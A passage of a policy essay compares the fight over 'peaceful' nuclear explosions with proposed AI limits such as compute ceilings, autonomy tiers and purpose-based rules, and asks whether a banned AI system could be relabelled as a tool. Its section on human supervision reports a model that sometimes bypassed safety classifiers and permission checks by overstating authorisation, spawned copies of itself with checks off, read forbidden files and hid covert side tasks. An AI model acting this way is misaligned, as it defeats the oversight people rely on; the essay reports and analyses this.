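If Argentina and Brazil were right, a government could escape the ban by leaving off the bomb casing, and the treaty would have stopped very little. Mexico's reading makes it odd that the drafters mentioned devices similar to weapons at all. Those words could still apply under Mexico's reading, though, because Article 18 also lets a party collaborate with outsiders, so a nuclear-weapon state could have sold explosions as a service, as the NPT later provided for. On balance, Mexico's reading fits the treaty as a whole better, but Argentina and Brazil had clearer textual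 support than India ever had.

Nobody had to decide the question, because the treaty bound neither Argentina nor Brazil. Argentina signed it but did not ratify it. Brazil ratified it in 1968 but did not waive a condition that kept it from taking effect for Brazil until every eligible state had joined. Both countries built enrichment plants outside international inspection, and in 1991 Schmalberger still listed them among the "threshold" countries, which either sought the ability to make nuclear weapons or had it without saying so.

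Argentina and Brazil gave up their claim to peaceful nuclear explosions because their politics changed. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and their presidents began to visit each other's secret nuclear sites. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil went to an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, and threw a shovelful of lime into a shaft about 300 metres deep that the military had dug for a nuclear explosion. That November he and President Carlos Menem of Argentina jointly renounced nuclear explosives.

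In the agreement that followed, signed at Guadalajara in July 1991, Argentina and Brazil accepted that "at present no technical distinction can be made" between peaceful and military nuclear explosives, and agreed not to make, test or acquire either kind for as long as that remained true. They also set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors examine the other's sites. The Treaty of Tlatelolco came fully into force for both countries in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

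The same technical argument had not persuaded Brazil during the NPT talks, and it had not become any stronger since. But by then Argentina and Brazil were short of money, their civilian governments wanted control over the armed forces, and the suppliers' rules made foreign technology hard to buy. Accepting the argument now benefited both countries and required them to give up little. They agreed to stop relying on Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, though its wording has not changed.

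### China and the test ban

When governments began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests at Geneva in January 1994, the United States and the Soviet Union had already given up peaceful explosions. China, which had never had a peaceful explosions programme, demanded an exception for them. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) gives the fullest account. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban before reporting on the talks for British disarmament groups, so she was not neutral, but she followed the negotiations throughout and interviewed the chief Chinese delegate, Sha Zukang, among others.

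Sha argued that a disarmament treaty should not block peaceful technology, and that a populous country with little energy and few minerals per person could not permanently give up a promising method. Chinese officials admitted that the American and Soviet programmes had produced few if any economic benefits, but said this was no reason to ban the technology. To calm fears of proliferation, China proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states should carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, under strict international monitoring.

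India then proposed an amendment that would also extend the right to parties "which had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". India was the only country outside the five nuclear-weapon states that fitted that description. Johnson thinks India wanted to be recognised as a nuclear power and to embarrass China, its rival. Twenty-two years after the test, the label India had used to argue that it had kept its promises could have given it privileged status. Pakistan, though close to China, opposed any exception, arguing that "so-called peaceful nuclear explosions contribute towards nuclear proliferation".

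In February 1996 Iran put forward a compromise that nearly succeeded. A state could apply to carry out a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances, but would need the agreement of four-fifths of the parties. Russia circulated a similar idea for the treaty to suspend peaceful explosions until someone could conduct them without military benefit. Several governments that disliked peaceful explosions were attracted because they expected that no application would ever meet the conditions.

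Campaigners pointed out that a state applying to use the exception would have to show that its device worked and gave no military advantage, which would give it a lawful reason to employ weapons designers to produce one. The exception might therefore have justified research indefinitely, even if no state could ever use it. Iran's draft was also unclear about whether states without nuclear weapons could do this research, which the NPT forbids them. The objection persuaded Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico, and by the end of March most delegations opposed any such provision.

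Most delegates had assumed that China would eventually trade away its demand for an exception for peaceful explosions. By June they were less sure, because Beijing had staked so much prestige on it. On 6 June Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban, to be reconsidered at the treaty's review conferences. Canada, which had supplied the reactor India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test, worked with the Chinese delegation to turn this offer into a compromise the others could accept.

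Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no exception for purpose. If a party asks, Article VIII requires a review conference to consider permitting underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The first such conference is due ten years after the treaty comes into force. If it agrees by consensus to permit them, it can only recommend an amendment, which must "preclude any military benefits" and which any single party can block. China could therefore tell its own officials that peaceful explosions might still be permitted, while other states could be confident that they would not be.

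The negotiators had dropped purpose from the definition, but they still had to decide what counted as an explosion. Some officials in Washington had wanted to permit yields of up to 500 tons of TNT to check the safety of stockpiled weapons. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, two physicists at an American environmental group, replied that tests of only 100 to 200 tons could help to develop new designs. In August 1995 France and the United States accepted a limit of zero, and the other nuclear-weapon states followed. The treaty gives no number and no definition. The five powers also kept the right to experiments in which ordinary explosives shock plutonium but never cause a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some other governments criticised these experiments as a way of continuing to improve weapons. Governments can therefore still disagree about borderline experiments, but the disagreement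 is about a physical quantity.

### Reading Article V again

The test ban forbade the peaceful nuclear explosions whose benefits Article V of the NPT had promised. In February 2000 the Acronym Institute described Article V as already superseded. That was premature, because the test ban was not in force and the parties to the NPT had not declared the article superseded.

At the review conference of May 2000, the parties to the NPT affirmed by consensus that Article V's provisions "are to be interpreted in the light of" the test-ban treaty. As with Article 18 in Latin America, they left the old text in place and agreed to read it differently. Amending the NPT would have been much harder, because a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, would have had to vote for the change and then ratify it. By 2000 no one was defending Article V's promise of peaceful nuclear explosions,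 since no state had ever received one under it.

This reading came 26 years after India's test, but suppliers took only four years to repair their contracts, the step that addressed what India had done. Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, estimates in the magazine Asterisk that a stronger system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took three decades to build, and he counts India's test as one of the shocks that drove it. That is a fair description of the system as a whole, but the ban on peaceful explosions came about in a less orderly way. Governments gave up the exception after the people who had wanted to use it had lost interest, and only China put up much resistance.

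### What the test ban leaves open

The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated must all ratify it first. According to Johnson's book, nine of them had not ratified it at the end of 2008, and three of those, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had not signed it either. Indonesia ratified it in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine ratifications are again missing, including those of the United States and China. India refused to join in 1996, and when it next tested, in 1998, it called the devices weapons.

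The 2000 reading therefore interprets the NPT in light of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which is not yet in force. This matters for the five nuclear-weapon states and the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, but hardly for the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, because Article II already bars them from acquiring any nuclear explosive. A state that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose before it ratifies, but the CTBT's on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

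Recent news on nuclear testing and the NPT has been poor. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had told his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, explained that the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. At the NPT review conference in New York in the spring of 2026, a late draft of the final document still mentioned the risk that Russia, China and the United States would resume testing, according to an analyst quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference did not adopt the draft. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May in deadlock over Iran. It was the third in a row to fail, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final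 Document* (2026) dates the last agreed document to 2010.

The conference works by consensus and cannot reach it, so it will not withdraw its 2000 interpretation on peaceful explosions. But a nuclear-weapon state that wanted to test would now have little need to call the test peaceful, since it could say that it was testing a weapon.

Deflecting asteroids is the one proposed use of peaceful nuclear explosions that has outlived the rest. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth with only a few years' warning, a nuclear explosion near its surface might be the only way to deflect it in time. NASA told Congress in 2007 that such explosions would be 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it had studied. Such an explosion would break the 1963 test ban, which covers outer space and binds the United States and Russia now. It would also break the 1996 treaty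 if that were in force. The 1996 treaty's review clause would not help, because it applies only to underground explosions.

Deflecting an asteroid is a better case for an exception than mining or canals were. The benefit could be enormous, no cheaper method may exist, and outsiders could check the purpose because any observatory could see the asteroid. No state would need to acquire anything new, since the governments able to attempt it already have warheads. In a real emergency the parties would surely find a way to authorise the launch, perhaps through the United Nations Security Council. It is harder to decide what governments may do beforehand in the name of readiness. By 2014 the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons was keeping components of some surplus warheads while officials considered whether to use them against asteroids. There may be a sound reason for that, but a component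 kept for planetary defence is the same object as one kept for war, and the possibility of an undiscovered asteroid can justify keeping it indefinitely.

### Nuclear trade returns to India

The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards shut India out of almost all nuclear trade, because India would not open its military sites to inspectors. The United States decided to change this in 2005, mainly to build a closer partnership with India. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed, at American urging, to exempt India from the rule. In return, India separated its civilian and military plants and placed 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under IAEA safeguards. It also repeated its voluntary promise not to test.

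Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted the exemption to lapse automatically if India exploded another device. The final text instead provides for members to consult. American law is stricter and would cut off exports after a test. Critics objected that India had obtained civilian trade without renouncing nuclear weapons, as other states had done to get it, and the objection is hard to answer. Supporters replied that 34 years of exclusion had not led India to disarm and that it was better to have more reactors under inspection.

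The exemption did not revive the exception for peaceful explosions. In its agreement with the United States of October 2008, India undertook not to use what it bought "for any nuclear explosive device", for research on one, or for any military purpose. In 1970, the United States had pressed India to interpret its older promises as ruling out any nuclear explosive device, and India had refused. India never put the CIRUS reactor under inspection. It had agreed to close the reactor as part of the separation, and shut it down on 31 December 2010.

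Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with India in June 2010, 36 years after the suspension, and it took effect in 2013. In 2015 the Canadian company Cameco contracted to sell India about 7 million pounds of uranium over five years. In March 2026, while Prime Minister Mark Carney was visiting New Delhi, Cameco agreed to a larger sale, worth about 2.6 billion Canadian dollars, for delivery between 2027 and 2035.

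Canadian uranium can go only to reactors under safeguards, so Canada has the inspections it lacked at CIRUS and no longer has to rely on India's definition of "peaceful". But India has limited uranium of its own. Every ton it imports for its inspected reactors frees a ton of its own uranium for the reactors it keeps closed to inspectors, and no wording in a supply contract can prevent that.

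## What would proposed limits on AI still permit as a tool?

The main proposals to limit AI would still permit most of the AI people used in 2025, including chatbots, self-driving cars and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Some writers judge whether a system is acceptable by how much computation went into training it, and others by the field it works in, whether it acts on its own, or how well it performs. Stated purpose, the basis of India's defence of its 1974 test, matters little in the proposals but a good deal in existing law.

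### Why ban some AI and keep the rest?

Proposed limits on AI would still permit "tool AI", meaning AI that is narrow, does not act on its own, or both. The term goes back at least to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research group, for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent pursuing goals. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the group's co-founder, replied that the difficulty would return when people had to check the program's plans and choose between them.

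In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that many specialised AI services, each doing a bounded task, could together provide general abilities without anyone building a single general agent. Drexler's services are safe because each has a limited job, rather than because they leave the acting to people, as Karnofsky's tool does.

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, have written the most detailed proposal for a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It starts from how developers make AI, with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can edit the weights to give a system a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act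 in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the misuse of AI that remains a passive tool. They expect no recovery from a system capable enough to take control permanently, so they want governments to stop its development until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

They support this with a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. These are guesses, and most respondents gave a lower figure. But a government could be less pessimistic than MIRI and still think it worth giving up some technology to reduce a risk of that size.

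### A ceiling on training compute

Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the MIRI draft, governments would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its plans, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

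Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper one in about two years. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that many chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The upper limit is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by then between 50 and 100 models had probably exceeded the upper limit.

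Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep running existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. A ban on running them would be hard to enforce because many of the weights are already public. The agreement would cover whatever models existed when it took effect, so any delay would permit stronger ones. Scher and colleagues concede that if one of these models were dangerous to run, governments would need to control use as well as training, which would be more invasive.

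They would have preferred a limit based on what a system can do. They settled on compute because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities that early. A numerical limit also prevents disputes over wording, and the long argument over "peaceful purposes" supports them here. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which set a limit of 150 kilotons.

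The draft has to rely mainly on a numerical limit because artificial superintelligence, which it is meant to prevent, is almost impossible to test for. It defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and no inspector could safely confirm that. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

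Miotti's older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has the same ceiling but would also bar governments from letting anyone possess or use systems above it. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, added a separate ban on human-level AI "for civilian or military purposes". A civilian aim would be no defence under that wording, as under the NPT's ban on "other nuclear explosive devices".

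A fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could train a model within the limit that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start.

### Permitted research and permitted fields

For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. The agreement's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor.

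Application-specific research "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities" would be "permitted and encouraged". The draft mentions medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The field alone does not determine whether research is permitted. A drug company that found a much cheaper way to train any large model would be doing restricted research, even if it only wanted new drugs.

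The training ceiling has exceptions by field too. The technical body could authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, under its own oversight, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The United States or China could veto any of these. An official would have to decide whether a proposed system belonged to a permitted field, and the developer would have an interest in getting it approved.

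The proposal's best reason for sorting AI by field is that it limits the harm a ban would do. The proposal attributes the danger to general ability, and a system that reads X-rays can be very useful without it. It acknowledges that the restrictions would have to be fairly broad within AI, but expresses the hope that they would do little damage elsewhere.

MIRI's position has softened. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, had no exemption for application-specific research. It restricted any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Exceptions to the training ceiling needed approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council. The newer text permits more useful work, but it gives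 more discretion to whoever decides what counts as an application.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines Tool AI as "a controllable tool for human use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement". Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. He would put the heaviest restrictions on systems that combine three properties, which he defines with examples. Of the systems in the table, MuZero learns games, AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI models.

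| Property | A system is strong in it if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | does many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to" | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
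| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general system means a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

A developer could, without a licence, train a system that was strong in only one of the three properties, though a regulator might ask for evidence of safety before release. A system strong in two would require registration and independent audits. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training and a guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level.

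Under Aguirre's proposal, only compute would trigger an outright ban, at 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. He estimates that the second figure is roughly 100,000 H100 chips running at once. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, and no developer had reached it when he wrote. He also counts more computation towards it, including the training of a large model whose output a company uses to train a smaller one.

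Aguirre writes that "we must not build AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system with all three properties, but his proposed rules would license one that met the standard. He relies on legal liability as a deterrent. The makers of such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. He expects most companies to hold back until they could prove their systems safe.

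Developers could escape this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. A weak system performs below human experts at its intended tasks, and a narrow one has a fixed and limited set of tasks. A passive system can do little without direct human control, "even under modest modification". That phrase, like "can easily be made to" in the definition of autonomy, makes the rule depend on what the system could be modified to do, regardless of how its seller labels it.

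Aguirre's strongest argument is that people are effective because they combine all three properties, so a machine that also had them could replace people altogether instead of helping them. If the machine far exceeded people, he argues, nobody could control it, even if it never rebelled. He compares this to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast as the boss.

Aguirre also argues that people would lose surprisingly little under such limits. The chapter "Engineering the future" in his essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes giving powerful narrow systems to human physicists and doctors instead of building artificial ones. He admits that cures would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost".

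His categories are less separate than they appear in the table. In his notes he concedes that improving one property tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier, even if it were narrow and passive, because of the knowledge it contains. The exception is sensible, but it means his three properties do not cover every danger he worries about.

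### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would lack agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals". One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. A human scientist or another program would decide what to do with the result.

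A system that cannot act can still influence events through its answers. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world. They would also ask it for predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect.

The main reason given for drawing the line at agency is that nobody knows how to give an agent goals that are reliably safe. Almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to preserve itself and gain power, since both help it succeed. A system that only explains its data would have no such reason. If this approach works, it removes the motive for dangerous behaviour, which limiting compute or restricting a system to a narrow field cannot do.

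Bengio and colleagues also claim that their design would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation would bring the model closer to it. If so, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold back the safest kind of advanced AI. They also hope to use the design to help build superintelligence safely, which MIRI's draft forbids under present conditions. But Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can confirm that a very large model has no goals.

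*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the proposal more formal by including a mathematical bound on the risk. It also discusses what a concrete design would need, which suggests that the design was still incomplete. In *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor supervises an agent. If the agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would first estimate the likely consequences. The permitted tool would then be part of a larger system that does act.

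### Stated purpose, tested capability and existing law

Bengio and colleagues offer a research plan, and no government has adopted the draft proposals by Aguirre, Miotti and MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their proposal under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, and still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, relies heavily on stated purpose. It bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and imposes duties on systems for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants. Regulators decide whether those duties apply by looking at the intended use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The argument for this approach is that the harm often depends on the use, since the same software might sort holiday photographs or pick out faces in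 a crowd.

The Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military purposes. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption adds duties but does not ban the model. Aguirre complains that the Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and that it governs only what companies release in Europe.

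A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Tests of what a finished system can do would measure danger more directly than either its purpose or its compute, since a small model might help someone make a virus while a huge one might be harmless. Aguirre relies on such evidence when he asks whether a system matches human experts, and when he requires developers to quantify the risk. The drawback is that a system must exist before anyone can test it, and by then someone may steal it or insist on using it. Bengio and colleagues add that a system can behave well in training and tests and then differently after release. The MIRI draft therefore uses tests only as a supplement, to pause a worrying training run or adjust the compute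 limits.

| What draws the line | Where it appears | Strongest reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The EU's AI Act | The harm often depends on the use |
| Field of application | Exemptions in Scher and colleagues | Narrow systems keep many of the benefits |
| Absence of autonomy | Bengio and colleagues; the "passive" category in Aguirre | A system without goals has no motive to resist control |
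| Training compute | Scher and colleagues; Miotti; the ban in Aguirre | Officials can apply it before a system exists |
| Tested capability | The "intelligence" property and safety evidence in Aguirre | It measures the danger itself |

The proposals differ widely on GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, the company could keep running it but could not train another like it. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so under his rules a developer could train a copy without approval after reporting the compute. Bengio and colleagues would consider it the wrong kind of system at any size, because its training began with imitating human writing, which they fear passes on human habits such as deception.

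### The view that no ban is needed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that some AI needs to be banned to keep the rest safe. In a 2025 essay, they call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

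Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, because hospitals, banks and other institutions take a long time to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In the meantime, organisations can control AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. They also think that attempts to stop AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few hands and leave everyone else badly prepared if the attempts failed. They would instead work on what they call resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. On this view, the law does not need to define a tool, because whether AI remains one depends on how people use it.

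Scher and colleagues agree that better defences are worth building but doubt that they would be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might be able to attack power grids or water systems before anyone had secured them. Scher and colleagues also accept part of the worry about concentrated power, since a government could abuse the authority to track chips and researchers, but they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a single company would be worse.

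Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for harms that arise when institutions use AI, because institutions can refuse, wait or add checks. It is weaker for a system that escapes its developer's control during training or testing, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not prevent that.

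## Could a prohibited AI system be declared a tool?

A developer could declare a prohibited AI system a tool wherever the rule depends on the developer's own description of it. India could call its 1974 explosion peaceful because its promises to Canada and the United States depended on purpose, which nobody outside India could check. An AI developer would be in much the same position under a rule about stated purpose. Relabelling would help it less under a rule about autonomy or field of application, and hardly at all under a ceiling on training compute.

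Supporters of limits on AI already use nuclear treaties as models. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft agreement, Scher (2025) compared the agreement with the NPT's bargain over civilian nuclear power. He added that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, so the useful product is hard to separate from the harmful one, whereas nuclear weapons have a plainly dangerous purpose. A device that could dig a canal could also destroy a city, so that difference does not hold for peaceful nuclear explosions, which are a closer parallel to advanced AI than power stations are.

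A developer could redescribe a system by declaring a harmless purpose, giving one version of it a milder name, pointing to the people who supervise it, or calling it a component that does nothing on its own.

### A declared purpose

India could easily claim that its explosion was for mining and earth-moving, and the plainest evidence against this claim came 23 years later, when Ramanna said the device was a bomb. An AI developer would instead claim that its system was for research, safety testing or defence.

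Some laws and proposals give such statements weight. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military purposes or systems developed and used solely for scientific research. MIRI's draft would let its technical body authorise training runs above the ceiling for safety evaluations. These exceptions have sensible reasons, but a safety exception could require the very thing the ban is meant to prevent, because people who study how dangerous AI behaves need dangerous AI to study. Campaigners made the same objection to Iran's compromise in the test-ban talks, which would have given weapons designers a lawful reason to keep working.

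Cyber defence is a harder case because the defensive purpose may be sincere. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that the company would lift some safeguards on one version of a new model for a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the American government. The same model can find software flaws for defenders to repair or for attackers to exploit.

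Legislators can add a second test so that a ban doesn't depend only on the purpose a provider declares, as the EU did in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, bans the sale of systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also does so if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Calling a system that meets this second test a photo editor would not exempt it.

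The second test does for these systems what the words "any nuclear explosive device" did for nuclear exports after India's test. It applies from 2 December 2026, so nobody knows yet how well it works. Regulators will probably find it easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because anyone can recognise the forbidden output and a regulator can act when the first example appears. Purpose still matters in parts of the rule. A person who uses such a system breaks the ban only if they use it to make the forbidden material. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators' published reasons, authorities may still use a system that generates abuse material, either for criminal proceedings or to test whether it complies, where national law provides a defence.

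### One model under two names

India's device was the same object whether people called it a peaceful explosive or a bomb. One current AI model also has two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for a 1 September release, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

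The company had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a user sent Fable 5 certain risky requests, the system passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 could not complete them.

None of this is evasion, since no law bans either version and Anthropic told customers that the two were "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", as quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The release shows that a developer can have honest reasons for describing one set of weights in two ways. A regulator would then have to decide whether to classify the weights or the product.

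It makes a large difference whether a regulator classifies the weights or the product. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that judgement is about the weights. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 are meant to stop the public from getting that help, so a regulator who looked only at the product might reasonably put it in a milder class, but a thief who copied the weights would have the same model whatever it was called.

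The restricted version also reaches more people than its access rules suggest. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to all its Enterprise customers. The product scans software for flaws and proposes repairs for a person to review. Customers cannot use it to put arbitrary questions to Mythos 5.1, so it does not bypass the vetting. But "available only to vetted users" is accurate only for direct access to the model, because the product makes some of its capabilities available more widely.

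Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. The second phrase probably refers to the form that Anthropic tested, but a rule that depended on whether a model had safeguards would have to specify which form counted.

The safeguards are a good answer to the comparison with India, because they change what a user can get from the model, while India's label changed nothing about the device. Outsiders can also test the safeguards by trying to get around them. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. India's reactors may be a better nuclear parallel. Plutonium from CIRUS and from the Rajasthan power station could equally have become a weapon, but inspectors watched only one of the two, and it was reasonable for governments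 to treat them differently. This defence of the milder name holds only while the safeguards stay on, and the developer controls them and removes some for approved customers.

### A claim of human supervision

There was supervision of a kind at CIRUS, but India carried most of it out itself.

AI developers are in a similar position when they describe their systems as working under human direction. The claim matters because several proposals treat a system as a tool if humans control it. Companies are most tempted to make it about AI that does AI research, where they have much to gain from letting the system work alone and only their own staff are present.

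Anthropic assesses Mythos 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in this kind of work, and reports that testing by the outside research organisation METR was consistent with that. Anthropic's monitoring of the model inside the company found that in rare cases it worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other copies of itself or helper programs with permission checks switched off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Anthropic judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task and not to pursue a goal of its own.

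That is a low rate, and the company deserves credit for publishing it, but it includes only what the monitors caught. Similarly, India's yearly count of fuel elements at CIRUS would not have shown what happened to the plutonium inside them. During outside testing, a partner of the company also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at finishing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also found that the model is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another of its models, to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify.

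A developer could truthfully claim "human supervision" whether a person approves each step, reads the finished work, or could stop the system but never looks. A regulator would learn more from how often people refused or changed what the system proposed, although a low figure could mean either that the system was good or that nobody was checking.

The European Commission has proposed the most direct answer, which is to ignore the claim that a system is only a tool. According to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk under the AI Act, because a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. A provider therefore cannot move a system into a lower class just by requiring someone to oversee it. Human oversight is one of the duties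 that come with the high-risk class.

The EU can ignore supervision because its classes depend on use. A rule that bans autonomous systems has to consider supervision, since autonomy partly means acting without it. Aguirre's definition also covers systems that could easily be made to act alone, so whether the company currently supervises its system would not matter.

### A component that does nothing alone

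India could not have used its 1974 device in a war, but engineers could have added the missing parts without another test, so their absence was weak evidence about what weapons India could soon have had.

A language model is similarly incomplete, since by itself it only takes in and produces text. It starts to act when a program passes its output to other software, such as a web browser or code editor, and feeds the result back. A developer could therefore accurately describe even a very capable model as a passive component until someone connected it to other software. Connecting a model is also far easier than fitting a nuclear device into a missile. Anthropic tested the same weights that answer questions in Claude Fable 5.1 on long software projects, computer use and directing groups of agents.

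The European Commission's draft would deal with this by judging the combined system. Where several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system. It applies the same rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A module that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption inside the larger system. The stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class "by system design". Freshfields, a law firm, reads the remaining exception as limited to genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose.

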